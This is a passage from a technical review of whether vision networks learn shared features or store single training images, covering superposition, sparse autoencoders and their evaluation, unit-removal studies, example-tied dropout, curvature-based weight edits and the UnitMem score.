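|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lorry | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brick wall | −0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and lorry | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
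| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone can be recovered exactly from the activations, even though the first unit responds to all three features. When two features occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and a picture with all three produces the same activations as a picture with none. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most pictures.

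Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to represent five artificial features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

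Superposition can also make a linear probe do badly on a shared feature that the next layer could recover almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues put two features in a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions, each present with probability $p$. A readout that sets negative values to zero explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is 99% for $p = 0.01$. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are.

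A polysemantic unit does not prove superposition. Rotating a layer, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet, also makes single units respond to a mix of concepts, but it adds no features and keeps perpendicular feature directions perpendicular. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by how much feature directions overlap and whether the features can be read back, not by how single units behave.

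### Directions that are easier to interpret than units

If features lie along directions that combine several units, some of those directions should be easier for people to interpret than the units themselves. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested this in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They represented each image by its averaged activations in the layer's 256 channels. They then grouped the images' activations with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and treated each cluster as defining one direction.

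To score a unit or direction, Klindt and colleagues took the five images that activated it most and averaged the similarity between every pair. They measured similarity with a second image network whose judgements roughly track human ones. As a check, they had this second network repeat the task in which people chose between two photographs. In early layers it agreed with people moderately well, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

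The K-means directions scored higher than the single units and the directions from several other methods, whether the researchers used 128, 256 or 512 clusters. In the simulated choice task, the directions were also more predictable than units for images from the middle of the range, where people had understood single units poorly. The gain was largest when the simulated choices were based on colour and smallest when they were based on class label.

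Klindt and colleagues split the 256 units into the half that scored best and the half that scored worst when read one at a time, then searched for directions within each half separately. Directions from the two halves scored about equally well, so the units that made least sense individually carried as much recognisable structure in combination as the others did.

Two things weaken the result as evidence of learned, shared features. Untrained versions of the network also showed a gap between directions and units, so part of the gap comes from the images and the network's design. The score also can't distinguish a shared feature from a single stored example. Five near copies of one photograph would be extremely similar to one another, so a direction that responded only to that photograph could score near the top.

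### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders have since become the usual tool for finding such directions. Training one needs no labels, only the activations of a finished network. For an image encoder that divides pictures into patches, the input can be the list of activations $e$ for one patch. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the two halves of the calculation as

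$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder on the left subtracts a typical activation $b_{\text{pre}}$ and computes one weighted sum for each entry in the dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has units. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. The decoder on the right multiplies each dictionary direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its remaining value in $z$ and adds up the results to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make $\hat e$ as close to $e$ as possible.

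The sparsity rule comes in two main forms. In a TopK autoencoder, $\sigma$ keeps the $K$ largest values and discards the rest. The older form keeps every positive value but charges for it, by minimising

$$\lVert e - \hat e\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k |z_k|$$

where a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer directions active. Without either rule, a dictionary larger than the layer could rebuild the activations perfectly in countless meaningless ways.

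In the example with the dog, the lorry and the wall, suppose that the dictionary holds the three directions 120 degrees apart, $K$ is 1 and the offsets are zero. A lorry of strength 2 gives the activations −1 and 1.73. The encoder computes −1 for "dog", 2 for "lorry" and −1 for "brick wall", and keeps only the 2. The decoder multiplies the lorry direction by 2, which recovers the original activations. The second dictionary entry therefore detects lorries, which neither unit does alone.

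For the question of sharing, the useful part is $z$. A researcher can count how many different images use each direction. If $z_k(x_{ij})$ is the value of direction $k$ on patch $j$ of image $i$, the count is

$$n_k = \#\{\, i : \max_j z_k(x_{ij}) > 0 \,\}$$

after merging near copies of the same image. A direction with a count of 1 on the training images and 0 on the held-out ones is a candidate for a per-example memory. A direction that fires on hundreds of unrelated held-out images is not. The same count works in other kinds of network, including the diffusion models of a later section.

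The settings determine the average number of patches per image on which a direction is active, so only the counts for individual directions are informative. With $K = 38$, a dictionary of 7,680 directions and 196 patches per image, that average is $196 \times 38 / 7{,}680$, or about one, whatever the dictionary contains.

Sparse autoencoders are also likely to miss directions that store single examples. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some present in 6% of samples and others in about 3 in a million. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. A direction active for only one of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs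 would be rarer than any in this test. Omitting it would barely raise the autoencoder's training error, so its absence from the learned dictionary is weak evidence that the network has not stored that example.

### Six vision transformers compared

Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to measure how well people understand the features of six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were classifiers trained on labels. The other four were general-purpose encoders. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP were trained on pictures with text. They trained a TopK autoencoder on each model's final representation with the settings above, except that the dictionary for ViT-S was half as large.

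To compare similar features across models, the researchers chose one image from each of 559 broad groups of ImageNet classes. For each image and model, they selected the three directions that mattered most to a classifier built on that model, excluding directions active on more than 10% of patches. They analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

Participants saw an optimised image for a direction, nine photographs that strongly excite it, and maps of where in those photographs it responds. In the "where" task, they clicked on the spot in another photograph where they expected the direction to respond. In the "what" task, they described the direction in a short phrase.

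The score for a click depends on $p$, the share of the picture's pixels with a weaker response than the chosen spot. If $p_\mu$ is the same share for a pixel with the average response, then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click on a spot with an average response scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest spot scores close to 1. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the relevant parts of the nine photographs, with a chance level of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different participants' descriptions of the same direction.

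| Model | "Where" score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Different directions among the 1,677 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 1,012 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 1,305 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 1,119 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 1,018 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 545 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 896 |

All four general-purpose encoders scored lower on both tasks than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Participants were most confident about their descriptions for DINOv2, even though it had the lowest "where" score. The "where" scores depend somewhat on the method used to map the response. With a different method, ViT-B's score fell to 73.8 and SigLIP's to 57.8, but the broad order of the models stayed the same.

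Better performance was not associated with more understandable features. The rank correlation between the "where" score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48 (p = 0.33). For dividing a scene into labelled regions it was −0.54, and for telling which regions belong to the same object it was 0.12, neither of them significant. With only six models, the test could have missed a fairly strong negative relationship. The score correlated more strongly, at 0.91, with how tightly the response was confined to one part of the picture. Directions in the general-purpose encoders tended to respond over wide areas that mixed an object with its surroundings, which makes it harder for a viewer to point to a specific part of the picture.

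The "where" scores are evidence of sharing, since a participant can find the right spot only if the nine photographs have something in common with the tenth. The last column of the table gives more direct evidence. In CLIP, the 1,677 selections included only 545 different directions, so on average each direction was among the three most important for about three images from different groups of classes. In ViT-B the average was 1.3. These figures understate sharing, because they count only the top three directions on 559 images. They also show that sharing is different from ease of understanding, since participants located directions best in the model that reused them least.

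A dictionary also captures only part of the activations. For ViT-B, the autoencoder explained 72% of the variance, and the remaining 28% could encode a stored training example.

### Scores that disagree and pictures with one change

Colin and colleagues measured understanding with people. This is expensive, so most studies of vision autoencoders rely on automatic scores. Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven of these scores on 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and dataset. One score adapts a method from research on language models. A program divides each picture into 16 squares and captions each square. A language model receives the captions of five pictures that activate a direction, along with the activations, and proposes a concept. It then uses this concept to predict the activations on ten other pictures, five of which activate the direction strongly. The score is the correlation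 between the predicted and true activations.

The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, while every autoencoder reconstructed at least 89% of the variance. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what theory predicts. For instance, sparser codes tended to occur with dictionaries whose directions overlapped more. The language-model score did not correlate strongly with any other measure, including one designed to detect directions that respond to a single concept.

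These low scores have several possible causes. Captions discard visual detail, most of the guessed concepts were generic words, and some of the autoencoders were barely sparse. By the paper's measure of density, one type had about half of its directions active and another about a fifth, compared with under 1% for the third. The language-model score correlated at 0.62 with people's scores in a survey, which gives it some support. But the survey had only 16 participants, two directions and 14 usable pictures, and the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

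Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used labels that people had already attached to pictures instead of automatic guesses. They used one dataset of birds, with labels such as "spotted breast", and one of everyday scenes with named objects. For each label, they looked for the direction, or group of up to three directions, whose activity best matched it. Groups matched the labels better than single directions did, which suggests that autoencoders often split one concept over several directions.

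A match could still be a coincidence of habitat or background. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to edit pictures so that one thing changed and the rest stayed the same. A plain-breasted bird became a spotted one in the same pose, or an umbrella vanished from a street scene. They recorded how often the directions for the added property switched on, minus how often they switched off, as $\Delta_{\text{add}}$. They did the same for the removed property as $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and scored each autoencoder by

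$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose that across 100 edits the "spotted" directions switch on 40 times and the "plain" directions switch off 30 times, with no changes the other way. The score is then $0.4 - (-0.3) = 0.7$.

Trained autoencoders scored clearly above zero on both datasets, while an untrained autoencoder and random activations scored close to zero. The edits distinguish shared features from stored examples better than ordinary held-out images do. An edited picture is nearly a copy of the original, so activation along a direction that stored the original photograph should hardly change, while activation along a direction for spots should change in the same way for many different birds.

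The matched directions performed much worse than probes trained on the same labels, so the dictionaries had captured only part of what the encoder represents. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse. For TopK autoencoders on birds, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 directions, but the score on edited pictures peaked early and then dropped sharply. Some of the additional matches were apparently with things that often appear alongside the labelled property, not with the property itself.

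### Different seeds and random dictionaries

If a dictionary lists the features of a network, a second autoencoder trained from different random starting weights should find the same ones. Colin and colleagues counted a direction as recovered if the second dictionary had one with a cosine similarity above 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees. The second dictionary recovered between 50% of directions (CLIP) and 84% (DINOv2). Unrelated directions in a layer of this size would almost never come that close, so chance doesn't explain the overlap, but in two of the six models about half of the dictionary depended on the starting weights. Restricting the comparison to the recovered directions changed the "where" scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead.

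Most other work on this problem concerns language models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, including Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. It also describes two replies. Lan and colleagues found that the features span similar spaces even when the individual features differ. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur. On this view, the autoencoders find the same region of the layer but divide it differently, much as a continuous range of curve angles can be divided into detectors at different points.

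Ghosh and colleagues add that part of the instability comes from too little data. In one language model, 2% of the features an autoencoder learned from 5 million words and word fragments closely matched those learned from 500 million. With 50 million, the share rose to 29%. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality with far less data.

Korznikov and colleagues raised a more basic doubt by comparing trained autoencoders with versions that had partly random weights. In one version the dictionary directions stayed fixed at random values. In another they could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. A third kept the encoder's directions random and trained the rest. These are the results for one type of autoencoder on one layer of a language model:

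| Version | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one direction | Changing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best random version scored 0.87 on an automatic interpretability measure, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures don't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

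The trained autoencoders were still significantly better than the baselines at explaining variance in all 30 comparisons across models and layers, at finding concepts in 21 and at changing facts in 20. The baselines are also less random than their name suggests. A direction held to a cosine similarity of 0.8 can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction learned in training, and its encoder trains without constraint. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs".

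Another defence is that features belong to groups of directions, so tests of single directions miss them. An example would be the 16 directions that together represent curves at every angle. Korznikov and colleagues answer that random versions of the autoencoders did only 3–8% worse than trained ones at finding a concept with five directions at a time. They add that most uses of autoencoders label or alter directions one by one, which makes sense only if single directions have meanings.

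There is less evidence from image networks. Korznikov and colleagues looked at rarely active directions in four layers of CLIP, using trained autoencoders and untrained ones with random weights. Some trained directions in the third and ninth layers had clearer themes than the random ones, but many in the fifth and seventh were ambiguous. They judged the directions by eye, without scores. Klotz and colleagues used edited pictures and separated trained from untrained autoencoders much more clearly, which suggests that the overlap in other studies comes at least partly from weak measures.

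Szegedy and colleagues found that even random directions in a layer pick out images with a common theme. If the layer stored each image as an unrelated pattern, a random direction would pick out a random set of images. The similarity may come partly from the pixels rather than from training, as with probes on untrained networks, but a layer of separate memories would not produce it.

### Mixed units and per-example memory

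Whether a unit has one meaning and whether it serves one image are separate matters. A unit that fires on cats and cars in general responds to thousands of photographs, including ones the network has never met, and removing it would affect all of them. Nor does the mixture prevent the network from using it. Suppose that unit $M$ outputs 1 for a cat or a car, and unit $N$ outputs 1 for a cat or a lamp. A unit in the next layer can compute

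$$\max(0,\; M + N - 1)$$

which is 1 for a cat and 0 for a car or a lamp alone. It makes a mistake when a car and a lamp appear together without a cat, the same kind of interference as in the example with three directions. "Cat" is a shared feature in this network although no unit in the earlier layer detects it.

A unit that had stored one photograph of a cat and one of a car could have much the same top images as a unit that responds to cats and cars in general. Testing the unit on held-out images of cats and cars would distinguish these cases without requiring anyone to name what the unit detects.

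A unit that stored a single training image would be unusually easy to interpret, because the training images that activate it most would be copies of one picture. Units that respond to puzzling mixtures are therefore slight evidence against this simple form of storage. But memories spread over many units could look just as confusing as shared features, and a toy model discussed in a later section stores its training examples this way, in superposition.

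The weight of a failed search for clean concepts depends on how much more often it would happen under one account than under the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{memory}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{sharing}\mid\text{failure})} = \frac{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{memory})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{sharing})}\times\frac{P(\text{memory})}{P(\text{sharing})}$$

The search also often fails when the network has learned shared features, because of superposition, rotated directions, concepts split over several dictionary entries, responses spread over a whole scene, or captions that omit the relevant detail. Because failure is common under both accounts, the first ratio on the right is not far from 1, and a failed search changes the odds little.

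## Finding and removing units that hold memories of single images

Researchers have also looked directly for memories of single images. They have scored units on how exclusively each responds to one image, and have removed units to see what the network loses. In many of these experiments, the researchers gave some training images wrong labels, so the network had to memorise them. If one photograph of a frog is labelled as a ship, for example, the network can't work out that label from what it learns from other photographs.

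### Memorising networks lose accuracy sooner

Morcos and colleagues switched off more and more units, in random order, in three kinds of network: a small fully connected one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. In all three, networks trained on shuffled labels lost training accuracy sooner than those trained on correct labels, although a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster loss. For digits and CIFAR-10, the researchers also added random noise to every unit at once, which also did more damage to the memorising networks.

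Their explanation is that unrelated labels take up more of a network's capacity than a general rule does, so removing a unit at random is more likely to destroy something the network needs. This doesn't mean that each unit stores one image. In a network built that way, removing a unit would erase one label and leave the others intact. Suppose instead that each label depends on $k$ units and fails when any of them is missing. After the removal of a random fraction $f$ of the units, the share of labels that survive is about

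$$(1-f)^k$$

If recalling a memorized label requires all $k$ of the units that store it, removing a random fifth of the network's units leaves about 80% of the labels intact when $k = 1$, but only 33% when $k = 5$. Networks whose accuracy drops sharply when units are removed are therefore more likely to have spread each memory over several units than to have stored each image in its own unit.

Shuffled labels are an artificial case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on the true CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the training images and the size of the training steps. The five networks that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks, trained with 96 different settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy. The pattern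 therefore also appears in ordinary training, but a network could depend heavily on a few units for reasons other than memorisation.

Removal can also miss a memory that exists in several copies, because removing any one copy will appear to have no effect. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step. Digit networks trained with dropout on random labels lost little accuracy until Morcos and colleagues had removed about that share of units, and then declined much faster than networks trained on true labels. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a memorising network could withstand dropout by making just enough copies of each piece of information.

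### Selective units and important units

Morcos and colleagues tested an assumption made in many studies, that a unit matters to a network if it responds mainly to one class. They used the class version of the selectivity index from the first section, which compares a unit's mean activation on its most activating class with its mean over all other classes. They computed the index for each unit on test images, then removed the unit and measured how much the network's error grew. The rank correlation between selectivity and the growth in error was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where the less selective units mattered more. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing a highly selective unit did no more harm than removing any other.

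A trained network has adjusted to the units it has, so removing one can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, controlled selectivity during training instead. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} - \alpha\,\bar{s}$$

$L_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and $\bar{s}$ is the average selectivity of the units outside the output layer. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selective units and a negative one discourages them.

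In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, average selectivity was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.6% without the extra term. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was still no worse than without the term, and it fell only when selectivity dropped to about 0.10 or less. In a smaller network for CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only 2% in accuracy. Even the mildest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and the strongest reduced it to about 25%.

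Class detectors might have remained in directions that combine several units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. Some class detectors may therefore survive close to the output, but most of the network can function without them.

These findings seem to conflict with the ski resort experiment, in which removing 20 units brought recognition of one scene close to chance. That experiment measured accuracy on one scene, whereas Morcos and colleagues measured error over all classes. A 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Leavitt and Morcos, helps reconcile the two results. It found that removing class-selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the class the unit responded to most strongly, and that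 gains on other classes often hid these losses in the overall accuracy.

A unit that responds to many classes may still detect a shared feature, such as fur or a wheel, so low class selectivity is not evidence of stored examples. Morcos and colleagues also caution that they measured selectivity for classes, not features.

### Counting the units behind one label

Maini and colleagues worked with single images. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, trained a small ResNet on the whole set, and then removed units until the network changed its label for a chosen image. At each step they removed the unit $j$ in layer $l$ with the largest value of

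$$\Big[\nabla_{\theta_l}\Big(\ell(x_i,y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\ell(x_m,y_m)\Big)\Big]_j$$

where $\theta_l$ stands for the layer's weights and $\ell(x,y)$ is the network's error on image $x$ with label $y$. The search therefore favours units whose removal would harm image $i$ but not the training set in general. To keep it from exploiting weaknesses of the kind behind adversarial examples, they added noise to the image and averaged the network's predictions over five noisy versions.

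They did this for 1,000 mislabelled images and 1,000 correctly labelled ones. The network's prediction for a mislabelled image changed after 5.1 removals on average, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten removals. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also 10% higher after the removals for a mislabelled image than after those for a correctly labelled one. The number of removals can be used to detect wrong labels, since in a pair with one image of each kind, the mislabelled one needs fewer about 89% of the time.

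A low count may mean that a few specialised units hold the label, but it could also mean that the label was only just winning. If the assigned class leads its nearest rival by a margin $m$, and each removal reduces that lead by $c$ on average, the number of removals is about

$$k \approx \frac{m}{c}$$

An image of a frog labelled "ship" still has the features of a frog, which raise the score for "frog". The score for "ship" may therefore be only slightly higher, and removing a few units can change the prediction even if those units respond to hundreds of other images. The smaller damage to the rest of the training set is better evidence that the units are specialised, although some of the difference must come from removing a third as many units.

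### Memories in every layer

The units that Maini and colleagues removed were spread over several layers, and these layers were similar for mislabelled and correctly labelled images. This counts against an earlier belief that networks generalise in their early layers and memorise in the last few. In a second test, they reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the resulting network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. Since the retrained layer had not been trained on those images after the reset, the other layers must have contained the information needed to produce the wrong labels.

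Feldman and Zhang reached a similar conclusion about the final layer. They trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and then trained 4,000 new last layers, each on a random 70% of the images. For each image, they compared the last layers trained with it to those trained without it. Only 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks on such subsets. The frozen layers had already been trained on every image and placed the memorised ones close to others of their class, so a new last layer could label them correctly without being trained on them.

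For self-supervised encoders, Wang and colleagues used a measure called LayerMem, based on the distance between a layer's representations of altered copies of an image. If the average distance is $d_f$ in encoders that trained on the image and $d_g$ in those that did not, the score is

$$\frac{d_g - d_f}{d_g + d_f}$$

averaged over images. In a nine-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a standard self-supervised method, the score rose from 0.09 after the first convolutional layer to 0.31 after the eighth, by about 0.03 per layer. For the 50 most memorised images it reached 0.82. At that score, an encoder that never trained on the image places its copies about ten times as far apart as one that did. For the 50 least memorised images the score was 0.07, a difference of about 16%. In vision transformers, the fully connected layers added more than the attention layers, which pass information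 between patches.

LayerMem is good evidence that encoders memorise some of their training images, because it compares encoders trained with and without a given image. It does not show how a layer stores the memory.

### Confining memories to chosen units

Maini and colleagues also tried to choose in advance where a network would store its memories. Their method, example-tied dropout, divides the units after each layer into two groups. A fixed share stays active throughout training. The method assigns each training image a small set of the remaining units, which are active only while the network processes that image. Anything useful for many images should end up in the units that are always active, while details peculiar to one image can be stored in that image's own units. After training, the researchers switch off all the units tied to images.

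They tested this on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with 10% of the labels wrong in each. The last column below gives the calculated probability that a network with no memory of the wrong labels would match one by accident. With ten classes, a network that misclassifies a fraction $e$ of new images matches a randomly chosen wrong label with probability $e/9$.

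| Dataset | Correctly labelled training images, before and after | Mislabelled images given their wrong label, before and after | Test images, before and after | Expected agreement without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9%, 90.8% | 99.3%, 3.1% | 79.3%, 82.7% | 1.9% |
| MNIST | 100%, 99.2% | 100%, 0.1% | 99.0%, 99.3% | 0.1% |
| SVHN | 99.9%, 95.8% | 99.6%, 1.4% | 89.5%, 89.6% | 1.2% |

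Switching off these units erased nearly all memory of the wrong labels, leaving agreement with them close to chance. By contrast, a network with ordinary dropout and one with most of its weights removed both still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues found that enlarging the always-active group from 10% to 60% of the units raised accuracy on correctly labelled training images from 84.2% to 93.0%, but also raised agreement with the wrong labels from 2.9% to 4.9%.

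The experiment is the clearest case of units that act as memories of single examples, but the training method created those units. It shows that a network can keep shared features and memories in different units. The units in the removal experiment were scattered, which suggests that ordinary training separates features from memories less cleanly.

### Separating memories from shared structure in the weights

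Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a separation that exists after ordinary training. They used curvature, a measure of how sharply the network's error grows as its weights move away from their trained values. A memorised image has high curvature in some direction, because a small change to the weights involved can destroy the memory. But these directions differ from image to image. Suppose that a memory gives a curvature of 100 for one image out of 10,000 and zero for the rest, while a shared feature gives a curvature of 1 for every image. The averages are

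$$\frac{100}{10{,}000} = 0.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10{,}000 \times 1}{10{,}000} = 1$$

Averaged over the dataset, the memory's direction is therefore much flatter than the shared one.

To estimate average curvature, the researchers ran 10,000 ImageNet training images through the network. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, they recorded the activations $a$ coming in and the derivatives $g$ of the error with respect to the layer's output, and computed

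$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ and $u_i$ of $G$ are the main directions of the incoming activations and of the derivatives, and their eigenvalues $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$ give their strengths. Any weight matrix can then be written as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} (u_i^\top W v_j)\, u_i v_j^\top$$

where the curvature of each component is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. This calculation uses the network's own predicted labels, so it doesn't require anyone to know which images the network has memorised.

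Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet after assigning random labels to 10% of the images. In its last layer, the 10% of directions with the highest curvature responded more than twice as strongly to ordinary images as to memorised ones. They then edited fully connected layers in the first and last blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature. For comparison, they tried a simpler edit that keeps the largest components of each weight matrix and uses no images.

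| Version of the network | Randomly labelled images given that label | The same images given their true label | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Largest components kept | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Highest curvature kept | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

After the curvature edit, the network recognised the memorised images almost as well as held-out ones. Its training had never included the memorised images' true labels, so it must have been using features learned from other images. Those features were already in the network before the edit, but the memorised labels had overridden them. This agrees with the probing results of Ketha and Ramaswamy.

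The separation is incomplete. With 1,000 classes, a network with no memory of the random labels would agree with about 0.1% of them, so the remaining 3.5% agreement is mostly memory. Merullo and colleagues also needed to know the memorised labels to find which layers to edit. Flat directions also have uses other than memory. When they applied the edit to a language model, its arithmetic scores fell to 66–74% of their original level, and it forgot rare kinds of fact more than common ones. A direction that only a few inputs use looks flat on average, whether it stores one example or detects something rare.

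### A score for single images

Rare features cause the same difficulty for UnitMem, the measure that Wang and colleagues use to find memories in single units. UnitMem requires only one encoder and no labels. It first averages a unit's activation $a_u$ over altered copies $x'$ of each training image $x$:

$$\mu_u(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathrm{Aug}(x)}\,[a_u(x')]$$

Wang and colleagues averaged each unit's activation over ten copies of each image, altered in the same way as in training. They scored each unit with the selectivity index for single images from the first section, which is the unit's highest average minus the mean of its averages for the other images, divided by the sum of the two. They found high-scoring units in every layer of their encoders and concluded that a significant fraction of units memorise individual images.

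A rare shared feature can also get a high score, as the invented lorry detector did. Suppose that a unit fires at 1 on 100 of 10,000 images and at 0 on the others. The mean over the other images is $99/9{,}999 \approx 0.0099$, and the score is

$$\frac{1 - 0.0099}{1 + 0.0099} \approx 0.98$$

A unit that detects bicycles would have this score in a collection where one photograph in a hundred contains a bicycle. More generally, a unit that fires equally on a share $p$ of a large collection, and not on the rest, scores about $(1-p)/(1+p)$.

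The real scores are lower than that. For encoders tested on 1,000 images from STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, the average in each layer was between 0.35 and 0.41. A unit with a score of 0.41 responds about 2.4 times as strongly to its top image as to the average image. The highest score in any layer was about 0.91, which a unit would also get by firing equally on 50 of the 1,000 images. These scores are consistent with memories, because a unit could respond very strongly to one image and weakly to many others, but they can also be explained without them.

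Wang and colleagues recognised the problem and tested it using wheels, which appeared in about 30% of their STL-10 images. They recomputed the scores on 1,000 images of lorries, planes and cars, and on 1,000 images of cars alone. Nearly all of these images have wheels, so a unit that detects wheels would respond to almost every one, and its score should drop sharply.

| Images used | Highest score in the eighth layer | Average score in the eighth layer |
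|---|---|---|
| All ten classes | 0.905 | 0.409 |
| Lorries, planes and cars | 0.863 | 0.385 |
| Cars only | 0.870 | 0.397 |

The scores hardly changed, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the high-scoring units respond to unique characteristics of single images. The test shows that these units are not wheel detectors, but they could still be detectors of something that stays rare within the smaller sets. If 5% of all the photographs and 5% of the car photographs show something bright red, a detector of bright red scores about 0.90 in both cases. Testing the units on held-out images could distinguish such features from memories.

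### Images compared with classes

Wang and colleagues also compared a self-supervised encoder with a supervised network of the same design, both trained on CIFAR-100. They gave each unit a second score, ClassMem, which applies the class selectivity index to training images. In the self-supervised encoder, most units in every layer scored higher for single images than for classes. In the supervised network, a slight majority of units in the early layers also scored higher for single images, but most units in the later layers scored higher for classes.

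They interpret this as a difference between memorising images and memorising classes. Four imaginary units, tested on 10,000 images in 100 equal classes, show what the comparison can detect:

| How the unit responds | UnitMem | ClassMem |
|---|---|---|
| At 1 on all 100 images of one class, at 0 on the rest | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| At 1 on five images in each of 20 classes, at 0 on the rest | 0.98 | 0.68 |
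| At 1 on one image, at 0.01 on the rest | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| At 1 on one image, at 0 on the rest | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A unit that detects a feature shared across classes, such as a red surface, scores higher on the image measure than on the class measure. So does a unit that has stored one image and responds weakly to the others. A unit that responds only to its stored image scores the same on both. Comparing the scores therefore picks out class detectors, but it can't separate memories from all other kinds of feature. A self-supervised encoder receives no class labels, so there is little reason to expect its units to follow the boundaries between classes.

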